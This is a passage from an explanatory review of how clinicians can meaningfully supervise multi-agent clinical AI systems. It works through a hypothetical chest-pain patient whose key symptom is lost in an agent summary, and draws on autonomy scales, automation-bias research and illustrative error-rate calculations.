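# Human oversight of multi-agent clinical AI: what meaningful supervision by clinicians requires

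## Clinical AI agents and the points where a clinician can intervene

A clinical agent is an AI system that pursues a clinical goal over several steps, using tools or patient records. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some developers divide the work among several agents, so that one takes the patient's history, another proposes a diagnosis, and others draft treatment plans or watch for deterioration. Agents that pass information to one another and produce a joint result form a multi-agent system. Regulators and developers usually rely on a clinician to check what the agents propose. How much this check can achieve depends a good deal on where in the process it happens and what the agents have already done.

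For decades, hospitals have used clinical decision support, a simpler kind of software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, such as a drug interaction warning or a sepsis risk score, and leaves the action to them. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) treats agents as the next generation of this software and attributes the difference to four functions. An agent breaks a goal into steps (planning), carries them out with tools such as record queries and calculators (action), evaluates the results (reflection) and keeps context over time (memory). In their example, an agent told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment with drugs that slow clotting) would retrieve guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for interacting drugs and recommend a monitoring plan. This work used to require several systems or a person going between them. Physicians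 and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* drew a similar distinction, unprompted, between consulting a tool and delegating parts of a workflow.

Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, defines an agent as a model inside a "harness" that gives it tools, permissions and objectives. The harness runs the agent's loop of acting and observing, calls the tools and keeps the logs, but does no reasoning of its own. Hard limits on what an agent may do belong in the harness. If the agent has no permission there to release drug orders, the model's output cannot release one unless there is a security failure.

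### How several agents work together

A system can be agentic without being multi-agent. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic" for the capability to pursue goals without continuous prompting, and "multi-agent" for an architecture that distributes decisions among interacting parts.

Multi-agent systems usually have an orchestrator, an agent that interprets the user's goal, splits it into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and assembles the result. *Multimodal medical diagnosis* describes an orchestrator that may send a scan to an image-reading model, request more evidence when confidence is too low, and reconcile conflicting outputs. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) presents a design for hospital discharge in which a medication agent compares drug lists and flags discrepancies to the orchestrator. The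 system stops if missing chart data stay unresolved for two hours, and the orchestrator passes the case to the on-call clinician when a time limit runs out. Google's g-AMIE, a research system that interviews patients and prepares cases for a doctor's sign-off, also consists of several agents.

Other designs rely on argument among the agents. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) describes one framework in which specialised agents criticise and refine a medical answer until they reach consensus, and another that imitates a team meeting of different specialists.

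In any design, the agents need a way to share their findings. Often, each agent adds notes to a common record and then hands the case off to the next agent or to a person. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent late in the chain often works from a summary. A detail omitted from the summary stays missing unless a later agent or a clinician goes back to look for it. This is one reason to take seriously Kantor's remark that the clinically relevant "agent" may be the whole arrangement, because testing each part separately doesn't test the handoffs.

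### A patient with chest pain

A checkpoint is a defined point in a care process where a person can inspect, change or stop what the agents are doing. In a hypothetical example, Ruth, a 66-year-old, arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The department runs four agents under an orchestrator and could put a checkpoint at any of five places.

The intake agent interviews Ruth on a tablet. She says the pain came on suddenly two hours ago, felt like something tearing between her shoulder blades, and has since become a pressure in her chest. She has high blood pressure. The agent's summary reads "central chest pressure, two hours, history of hypertension". A doctor who opens the case now sees that summary, and can also read the transcript if the hospital makes it easy to access. The doctor can still change almost everything at this point, by questioning Ruth again or correcting the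 record. But the agent has already chosen the interview's follow-up questions, and its urgency rating may already have set her place in the queue.

A nurse records an electrocardiogram, which shows nothing specific, and takes blood. The blood test shows raised troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. From these results and the summary, the diagnosis agent ranks acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle) first, a clot in the lung second, and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery) a distant third. Dinc and Ardic sketch a similar agent for a 72-year-old with chest pain. It considers the same three conditions, retrieves guidelines, marks missing data and suggests next steps. A clinician must review the result before the patient hears any diagnosis.

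Ruth's doctor sees the ranked list with the findings for each condition, and can still reorder it or send her for a scan of the aorta. But an hour has passed, the agent has already chosen which old records to pull, and the screen doesn't show the words that would have moved aortic dissection up the list.

Next, the treatment agent drafts an order for aspirin and a weight-based infusion of heparin, which slows clotting. Before signing it, the doctor has a last chance to change the whole order before any drug reaches Ruth. The order is ordinary care for a coronary syndrome, but if Ruth has a dissection, heparin could make the bleeding much worse. The draft doesn't help the doctor tell which condition she has, because the dose fits the diagnosis and the diagnosis fits the summary. Rechecking the dose calculation would find no error, so the doctor would have to go back two handoffs to Ruth's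 own words.

If the doctor signs, the monitoring agent follows blood pressure, heart rhythm and repeat blood tests, and alerts staff when a value crosses a threshold that somebody chose for coronary patients. The doctor sees trends and alerts, and can stop the infusion, give the drug that counteracts heparin, or order the scan after all, but Ruth already has heparin in her blood by then. If the hospital also lets the agent adjust the infusion rate within preset limits, it may make several adjustments before anyone looks at the screen.

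The fifth checkpoint comes days later, too late to help Ruth, when a clinician reads the log. The clinician can compare the transcript, the summary and the orders to find the exact handoff where the tearing pain was left out. The hospital can then rewrite the intake template and search for other patients whose summaries lost similar details.

### Kinds of checkpoint

These five places call for different kinds of check. Under prior approval, the system cannot take a specific action until a clinician authorises it, as with the unsigned heparin order. In live supervision, a clinician watches the system at work and can interrupt it, as someone at the monitoring screen could. In retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the agents' actions after they have carried them out. A clinician can also override the system at any stage by rejecting or changing what it proposed, although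 an override can change less once the patient has received the drug.

With escalation, the system instead hands a case to a clinician when a rule or its own uncertainty triggers it. Clinicians save attention by reviewing only the escalated cases, but this works only if the trigger catches the cases that need them. A rule that escalates cases with missing data would not have helped Ruth, because her summary looked complete.

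Hospitals can combine these checks. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends explicit thresholds, based on the task and the harm an error could do, for which actions an agent may take automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate. In Dinc and Ardic's example, an agent that follows patients after surgery may retrieve laboratory results and assess trends by itself, but must consult a clinician before changing a drug dose or ordering imaging.

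Policy documents tend to reduce these distinctions to two labels. In a diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional society, a human is "in the loop" when they approve the AI's output before any action, and "on the loop" when they supervise an AI that acts independently and intervene if needed. These labels roughly correspond to prior approval and live supervision, but neither fits retrospective review well.

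Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes an agent that prepares low-risk packages of work for a clinician to review. Zhai calls this "human-on-the-loop supervision", though it sounds like "in the loop" on AMIA's definition. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describe "human-in-the-loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divide it into four loops. The clinical loop is the familiar one, in which a clinician accepts, changes or overrides an output. The other three cover a tool's design, its approval for use, and its monitoring and updating afterwards. A hospital can therefore have humans in several of these loops without anyone reading Ruth's transcript before she gets heparin.

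### From advice to delegated action

It is more precise to start from the action and ask who has the authority to carry it out. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, do this with a five-level scale, which they published in November. At the lowest level, A0, the system only supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. A2 is human-confirmed execution: the system prepares an action and a person releases it. At A3, which they call bounded delegated action, the system may act within set limits without asking about each case. A4 is adaptive autonomous management. Liu and Liu apply the scale to a task and an action together, within a particular workflow, so a single agent can sit at several levels at once. On a plausible reading of the definitions, Ruth's care would spread out like this:

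| Step in Ruth's care | What the clinician does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent summarises the interview | Reads it, or doesn't | A0 |
| The diagnosis agent ranks causes and suggests tests | Decides, and writes any order | A1 |
| The treatment agent prepares a heparin order ready for release | Authorises this order for this patient | A2 |
| The monitoring agent adjusts the infusion within preset limits | Approves the limits beforehand | A3 |
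| An agent manages the whole stay and revises its own plan as Ruth responds | Oversees the service, with no approval of each step | A4 |

Two of the four steps up this scale matter most for oversight. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. Above it, the system prepares something executable, and a clinician must give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation before release. At A1, a doctor who wants to give heparin has to write the order, and in doing so looks up the weight, picks the dose and probably thinks about reasons against it. This work acts as a safety check, although nobody designed it as one, and at A2 the doctor no longer has to do it. The doctor can agree with one click but needs several minutes and some confidence to disagree, so oversight depends on whether the authorisation really is informed.

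The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. Above it, the system may act without a clinician's prior approval of the particular case at the time. Clinicians instead judge the rule that sets which patients the agent may treat, within what limits, and when it must stop. A mistake in the rule then affects every patient it covers until someone notices. Live supervision and retrospective review remain, but they catch an action only once it is under way or finished. Only escalation can still bring in a person beforehand, if the system detects that the case falls outside its rule.

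The other two steps change less. Going from A0 to A1 adds a recommendation, which may influence the doctor, but the doctor still carries out any action. Going from A3 to A4 expands what the system is allowed to adapt, but case-by-case approval has already ended by A3. Some other scales don't mark the A1–A2 boundary, where advice becomes an executable order. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), for example, divides operation into assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous levels, and neither division falls at that boundary.

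Liu and Liu write that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task, and they don't present the higher levels as a goal. They also want independent evaluation of whether different people would classify the same system alike. That seems a fair concern, because the assignments in the table depend so much on local detail. For example, if the intake agent's urgency rating moves Ruth in the queue without anyone confirming it, that action belongs at A3, although it looks like clerical work.

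The level also does not measure the danger. The error in Ruth's care began in a summary, at A0, and caused harm through an order that a doctor approved at A2. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* cautions against treating informing, recommending and executing as a universal ranking of autonomy or risk, since the consequences also depend on the task, the setting and whether anyone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the requirement for human approval, which is a design choice, from reversibility, which is a property of the action itself, so a doctor's approval does not make a dose of heparin easier to reverse.

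Reversibility is too narrow a test for a patient whose condition keeps changing. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) adds recoverability, meaning that the people and systems involved can still redirect the patient's care to an acceptable course. Ruth's heparin can be only partly reversed, but her care remains recoverable if someone orders the scan in time. The faulty summary is easy to correct, but each hour it goes uncorrected leaves less time for a correction to help.

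### Supervising a workflow

Checking one answer is a limited task because the clinician has the question, the output and usually enough knowledge to compare them. But an agent's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of model runs, as Kantor points out, and the user often never sees what most of them contained. Kantor concludes that the supervisor is now trying to govern a workflow rather than inspect an answer, sometimes after the final product already exists. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about evaluation, which may now have to cover a whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions.

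Clinicians can't close the gap just by reading more output, because a workflow can go wrong even when no single output is faulty. In an example from Liu and Liu's paper on recoverability, a patient on a stable dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, is travelling when a test is due. Under a protocol that a clinician approved, the agent postpones the test briefly, continues the regimen, reports that the last result was in range, and closes the completed outreach task. A clinician who inspected these actions one at a time could reasonably have approved all of them. But closing the task may delete the only reminder, nobody may be responsible for the new test, and someone may take the old result as proof that the patient is fine today.

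The supervisor of a workflow has to track what earlier actions left unfinished, who is responsible for it, and how much time remains to correct course, none of which a single output contains. Liu and Liu propose a ledger of open obligations, each with a deadline and a named owner. The agent cannot close an obligation on its own. They would concentrate human review at consequential points, since reviewing every small action may be impractical. They also want the system's permissions to narrow automatically when conditions change. To take over, a clinician must reconstruct what has happened and accept responsibility, not merely acknowledge an alert.

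No prospective study has tested this proposal, and Liu and Liu concede that it may add little for short tasks that end in a clinician's review. They cite some support for their underlying concern from PatientAgentBench, a benchmark of patient-facing agents, on which agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks while the quality of their triage ranged from 32% to 88%.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Ruth's doctor would show this bias by signing the heparin order because the dose looks right, without asking Ruth again how the pain began. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who distrusts every output also falls short of this aim, because they reject correct advice.

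Having several agents can make this harder. Xie and colleagues, reviewing 21 articles on the ethics of such systems, list agreement among agents as one factor that encourages clinicians to defer. That agreement may be a false consensus, in which the agents have not checked the evidence independently. Ruth's diagnosis, treatment and monitoring agents all proceed as if she has a coronary syndrome. A busy doctor may see this as three separate opinions, although all three are based on one summary. A checkpoint on a diagram doesn't show whether the doctor has the time, information and authority to find that out.

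Prospective evidence on coordinated agents in routine care is still scarce. Njei and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2025 and found 43 studies of healthcare agents that met their criteria, most of them in simulations or laboratories. Few were clinical pilots or real deployments, and the studies rarely measured clinical outcomes or safety. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) graded 29 agents, many of them commercial products. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation, nine had early observational, laboratory or simulated evidence, and none had reached the grade for prospective studies of clinical impact. In a review published in November, Ardic (2026) still describes prospective evaluation in routine practice as relatively limited. The early deployments Xu and colleagues found were mostly administrative, so evidence about how doctors supervise AI in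 real care comes largely from single tools, which give a clinician one output to check and involve no handoffs between agents.

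## Arguments about what makes clinical supervision meaningful

Few studies have followed coordinated agents in routine care, so the case for relying on a clinician's check is still based largely on argument. Its strongest premise is that medical records leave out much of what matters about a patient. Ruth, the 66-year-old with chest pain, may look grey and frightened, and her daughter may mention an uncle who died suddenly at forty. A doctor at the bedside notices this within a minute or two, but an agent working from a typed summary receives none of it. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, law professor Price (2026) describes the clinician in the room as someone who "presumably knows the patient" and the hospital, but goes on to criticise how much regulators ask of that person.

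*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about where such knowledge is found. It analysed 64 Reddit threads, some of them about sending newborn babies and other patients home from hospital. Contributors described drawing on records, several professionals, bedside observation and the family to work out whether a patient was ready to leave. These accounts were unverified, and the discharges did not involve AI. They support the premise but also complicate it, because one person who held only part of the knowledge could end up responsible for the discharge. In Ruth's department, the nurse who recorded the electrocardiogram may have heard about the tearing pain, while the doctor who signs the heparin order may not have spoken to her yet. The argument from knowledge therefore supports review by somebody who has met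 the patient much more than review by a remote doctor who reads the same record as the agents.

Clinicians also owe patients a decision that somebody will explain and answer for. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said medicine is more than a collection of tasks and that human judgment matters alongside accurate diagnosis. Doctors who lose control over an AI system may struggle to justify decisions to their patients or to meet their own professional standards, according to *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control*. Patients seem to expect a doctor to keep that control. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. But duty and expectation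 only settle who is answerable, and Ruth's doctor can be fully answerable for the heparin without having noticed the error.

Doctors have long supervised people who do not yet practise independently. A senior doctor is responsible for trainees' work but does not re-examine every patient. Some US states require nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who diagnose and prescribe) to work with a physician, who may review only a sample of their charts. In both cases the supervisor allows more freedom as trust grows, and expects to be called when a case becomes difficult. Zhai's proposed agent, the "AI Resident", borrows from this tradition, as its name suggests.

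The precedent applies only in part. A senior doctor has done the trainee's job, usually does it better, and can guess where a tired trainee will make mistakes. If a trainee leaves the tearing pain out of a summary, the senior doctor can ask what the pain was like, and the trainee will probably remember. Ruth's diagnosis agent never received that detail, so asking it wouldn't help. One faulty intake template can also drop the same detail for every patient in the hospital, while a trainee sees a limited number of patients in a shift. Reviewing a sample of a nurse practitioner's charts is reasonable partly because the nurse has already completed years of training and passed examinations, but most of the clinical agents that Xu and colleagues graded have no comparable record.

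### The critique in the BMJ

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that patients cannot rely on clinician oversight of AI as a failsafe. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool then proves right, the patient is treated late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

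The example shows that the two choices have unequal consequences for the doctor, whatever the truth about the nodule, but not that the doctor will choose wrongly. A doctor who feels fairly sure that the nodule is a cyst may still order the biopsy, and if many doctors reason this way, their review will stop few of the tool's false alarms. Ruth's doctor has a similar incentive not to order a scan of the aorta before signing for heparin, because ordering it means calling radiology and explaining why a condition that the agent ranked a distant third deserves an urgent slot.

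The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization nevertheless all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this recommendation rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. In their view, it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* adds that clinicians usually care for several patients at once and make hundreds of decisions a day.

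Price reaches a similar view when writing about regulation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises Price's argument that the FDA and national bodies do some of the checking and hospitals do some, but both leave the rest to whoever is treating the patient. Small or poorly funded hospitals leave the most because they lack the staff to test a system themselves. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. A doctor looking at one X-ray is unlikely to discover this problem. Price also cites research showing that clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models, even with explanatory tools meant to expose the flaw.

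*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Abulibdeh and colleagues call the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance". They note that in many poorer countries, where one clinician may have an enormous number of patients, a safeguard that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic and might even add risk.

A different objection is that the doctor may make a good answer worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. On such tasks, doctors must sometimes be rejecting correct answers or failing to use them. The article concedes that the studies behind this finding do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice and that many participants had never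 used advanced generative AI. The tasks also came as finished case descriptions. The weak point in Ruth's care was the description itself, so an agent that reasons better than her doctor could still have been wrong about her.

### Four conditions, tested on Ruth's case

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for meaningful oversight beyond a clinician's presence. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge its recommendations and be able to intervene in practice. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls these conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

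Ruth's doctor needs to know facts about this particular system: the intake agent compresses the interview, its template has no field for how the pain began, and the later agents see only the summary. Learning in an AI course that language models sometimes make things up doesn't help much here, because nothing in Ruth's summary is made up. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that a supervisor of such a workflow may also need to know its current state, the actions it has already taken, what it will do next and what would make it stop. Ong, Merle and colleagues explain in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that pilots work under a comparable rule. A pilot should understand what the automation is doing at all times and, if that understanding is lost, should reduce the level of automation step by step or switch it off.

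Time to check the agents' work may be the hardest condition to protect. The doctor might need one minute to ask Ruth again how the pain began and three to read the transcript, but may have ten other patients. Checking is far more useful before the heparin is given than afterwards. A hospital may also have bought the agents to treat more patients with the same staff. Drawing on accounts of workload and a few predictions in the Reddit threads they studied, Atiku and colleagues suggest that employers may increase workloads because they expect savings, even though the checking still has to be done.

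The doctor formally has full authority to refuse the order, but a junior doctor may need a senior colleague's support to depart from the chest pain protocol, and a radiologist has to accept the request for a scan. The nurse who sets up the infusion also matters if they can hold it until somebody has spoken to Ruth. Atiku and colleagues do not see lacking the final say as a defect in itself, since several contributors described arrangements that worked because a frontline worker could escalate a concern and get a response. They also distinguish authority over an output from authority over the system. Ruth's doctor can correct her summary, but somebody else probably has to fix the template or suspend the intake agent.

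The practical ability to intervene depends on equipment and software as much as on the doctor. A scanner has to be available. If the doctor corrects the summary, the diagnosis agent has to rank the causes again, and the treatment agent has to withdraw the order it based on the old version. If the doctor stops the infusion, the monitoring agent must not restart it, even if its preset limits would allow that. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds the demanding test of whether the clinician can proceed safely when the system is unavailable. A department that has given all its intake interviews to an agent may not have enough staff to switch that agent off on a busy night.

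These conditions are more useful for finding a broken checkpoint than for proving that one works. A doctor could meet all four and still sign, because the summary is plausible and the dose is correct. "Knowledge of the system" also seems too narrow, at least in this short form, because the evidence that would have saved Ruth was outside the system, in the transcript or from Ruth herself. Atiku and colleagues ask more broadly whether the reviewer has access to the records, observations and reasoning that the judgement requires. They use "oversight asymmetry" to mean a mismatch between one specific duty to check and the capacities of the person who holds it. Ruth's doctor may be well placed to check a heparin dose but badly placed to check a summary. A hospital using a multi-agent system therefore has to ask again at each handoff whether the reviewer has what the judgement requires.

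*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly argues that an institution should specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and scope for independent judgment, with what power to reverse it, and how they document the review. Otherwise, a nominal checkpoint may satisfy the procedure but leave the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

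Long before clinical AI, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised concerns about human supervision of automation in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must also notice when the automation fails and then take over. This leaves the operator to handle the hardest moments of the job without the routine work that used to prepare people for them.

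Part of the difficulty is attention. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

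The half-hour limit bears most directly on live supervision, such as watching Ruth's blood pressure on a screen. For a doctor who approves orders one by one, the problem is complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as happens on an ordinary shift in an emergency department. Even a sensible doctor can be complacent in this sense. If the last two hundred draft orders were fine and the patient in the next bay is bleeding, it is reasonable to look at the bleeding patient, but a doctor who does so will also let the next order through if it is wrong.

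Reliability makes this worse. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors. It also warns that a plausible suggestion can stop them from considering less common diagnoses, and that they scrutinise an output less when it confirms what they already suspect. The last two risks apply to Ruth's case. Her doctor sees chest pressure and raised troponin in a patient with high blood pressure, and probably thinks of a coronary syndrome before looking at the agent's list.

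Bainbridge thought that even a plant operator with perfect attention would have an "impossible task" in monitoring a computer. The plant uses the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. A person can check the details only if the computer works by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Agents that perform hundreds of model runs per case don't meet that requirement by default, and a short explanation at the end doesn't let the doctor retrace the steps.

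Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. A hypothetical agent that adjusts Ruth's blood pressure drugs to keep her readings on target could hide the early signs of a bleed. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. Aircraft landing systems come fairly close, because pilots may use them only within certified wind limits. A language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, and Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can give such models comparable limits.

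Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence, which is that people without these skills would not know what they were looking at or looking for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

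An early sign of this in medicine comes from a study, cited by Ong and colleagues, of endoscopists who regularly used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. After they had become used to the AI, their detection rate without it was 6.0 percentage points lower than before. A single comparison can't rule out other causes, and Ong and colleagues say only that it suggests a potential dependency. For younger doctors, they worry more about "never skilling", in which AI handles the routine cases that trainees would have learned from.

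A doctor whose general skills are intact can still lose track of a particular case. Bainbridge described manual operators who sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A doctor who takes over Ruth's care when an alert sounds has not had that time to prepare. AHRQ points to a similar effect in documentation. People remember information better when they generate it themselves, so a clinician who lets software write the notes may recall less about the patient.

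### Error, review and workload in numbers

Some illustrative figures, which describe no real system, show how these difficulties add up. Suppose a case passes through six handoffs, and each one preserves everything that matters 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole chain works with probability 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so roughly one patient in six has at least one faulty handoff. To bring the whole chain back to 97%, each handoff would need to be about 99.5% reliable. The independence assumption matters less here than one might expect. If no patient ever suffered two errors, 82% of cases would come through intact, and if the errors always fell on the same patients, 97% would. (All of this assumes that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake.)

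Now add a reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the agents' proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer spoils. Review removes *e·d* errors and adds *(1−e)·f* new ones, so it reduces errors only if

*e·d > (1−e)·f*

Take a reviewer who catches 35% of errors and spoils 5% of correct proposals, and give that reviewer 1,000 proposals from a weaker and a stronger set of agents:

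| Per 1,000 proposals | Agents wrong 20% of the time | Agents wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 70 | 17.5 |
| Correct proposals the reviewer spoils | 40 | 47.5 |
| Wrong after review | 170 | 80 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker system and makes the stronger one worse. When a system's error rate is below 12.5%, this reviewer adds more errors than they correct. To help a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 1.8% of correct proposals.

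The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats every error alike. Catching the heparin error may save Ruth's life, while an unnecessary repeat blood test does little harm. With agents that are wrong 5% of the time, review is still worthwhile if the average error it corrects would have done more than about 2.7 times the harm of the average error it adds. That seems likely for an order that could kill and unlikely for the wording of a routine letter. The calculation also favors review by holding *d* at 35% in both columns, although research on complacency suggests that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong AI advice even when they have only one answer to check.

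Hospitals might respond by adding another check. If two checks each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss only 9%. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss 30%, and the second check adds cost and confidence without catching any more errors. Most real pairs probably fall in between. For example, if the second check misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, together they miss 18%. A pharmacist who checks Ruth's heparin order against her summary will miss what the doctor missed. A nurse who asks Ruth about the pain is a much more independent check, although a diagram of the process would show both checks the same way.

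Time also limits what a reviewer can do. If agents make 20 proposals for each of 30 patients, a clinician has 600 to approve. Spending 45 seconds on each, which is too short to read a transcript, would take 7.5 hours, nearly a whole shift, and leave little time to examine patients.

### Fewer checkpoints, placed by risk

The most common proposal is to match oversight to risk instead of reviewing everything. Yu wants protection to increase with the AI's authority, the potential harm, the urgency and how hard the action is to reverse. *Balancing Innovation and Control* likewise suggests guidelines that set human oversight in proportion to the potential harm to patients. In *Cautious optimism*, one member of the public similarly wanted a human always in the loop in critical domains, but accepted that lower-stakes systems might run independently if people could intervene after an error.

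The illustrative figures show what such a policy could gain. With agents that are wrong 5% of the time, the 600 proposals contain 30 errors. A reviewer who looks at all of them for 45 seconds each and catches 35% finds ten or eleven, and spoils about 28 correct proposals. Now suppose the hospital sends that reviewer only 60 proposals. In the same 7.5 hours, each gets seven and a half minutes, and perhaps the reviewer then catches 70% of the errors. If the 60 include 20 of the 30 errors, the reviewer catches 14 and spoils only two correct proposals. But if the hospital might as well have picked the 60 at random, they include about three errors, and the reviewer catches two. To catch more errors than the hurried review of everything, the selection has to contain more than half of them. (A hospital could reasonably accept a smaller catch if the 60 were the most dangerous proposals.)

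Oversight therefore depends on which steps are chosen for review, and Ruth's case shows how that choice can go wrong. A hospital that ranks steps by risk would probably put a checkpoint at the heparin order and none at the interview summary, which looks clerical. The doctor would then spend seven minutes carefully checking an order that matches its summary perfectly. A better rule would require a check where information is lost, before any action that depends on that information. Somebody would compare the summary with the transcript, or check it with Ruth, before any drug that affects clotting. To write that rule, the hospital must already know how its agents fail. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) also calls for stricter governance as autonomy and clinical consequences increase, but it lists autonomy thresholds and escalation rules for agents among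 the things that remain unclear.

Price would pair a limited role for clinicians with checks that don't depend on them. In the short term, according to The Regulatory Review, regulators and hospitals should define clear and limited tasks for the clinician and provide training and monitoring. In the longer term, developers should test systems with minimal clinician oversight, as if for use where medical expertise is scarce, and experts should audit random samples of the output once a system is in use. Random audits complement risk-based checkpoints well because they can find errors in steps that everybody thought were safe, but they come too late for the patients in the sample. A system that passes its tests without a clinician can also fail at a hospital unlike the ones in the tests, as the pneumonia algorithm did, so each hospital would need enough audits of its own to detect such a failure.

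### Friction at dangerous transitions

Zhai recommends "cognitive friction" at high-risk transitions, making the clinician think before the system proceeds. For example, before releasing heparin, the software might require Ruth's doctor to enter how the pain began, or to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the agent's list. Either step would produce some evidence that didn't come through the summary.

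One objection to adding friction is that it delays treatment. Patients with a true coronary syndrome also need treatment soon, and most patients who look like Ruth on paper do not have a dissection. Bainbridge's remark about logs also applies to any compulsory field, and a doctor who has typed "sudden onset: no" two hundred times may type it for Ruth out of habit. Friction probably works best when it is rare and requires information the doctor can only get from the patient. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aiding, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. If a doctor has to reach an independent diagnosis each time, the agent saves less time, and a hospital that bought it to save time will be tempted to remove the requirement.

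Hospitals already have friction, but it often makes disagreeing with the software harder than agreeing. In the thyroid example, the doctor who disagrees with the tool has to do extra documentation. A hospital could instead ask for a short reason whenever a doctor accepts a dangerous proposal, and make it easy to reject one. This wouldn't remove the doctor's worry about liability, but it would stop the software from adding to the pressure to agree.

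### Bounded delegation and the cost of keeping skills

Bounded delegation, level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, leaves some tasks to the agents and the rest to clinicians. In Zhai's more cautious version, the agent only prepares work that follows a protocol, and each item links to its source. Clinicians who don't have to review everything could spend more time on cases where their judgement adds most. Delegation also avoids the worst column of the table above, in which a hurried human reviews proposals that are nearly always right.

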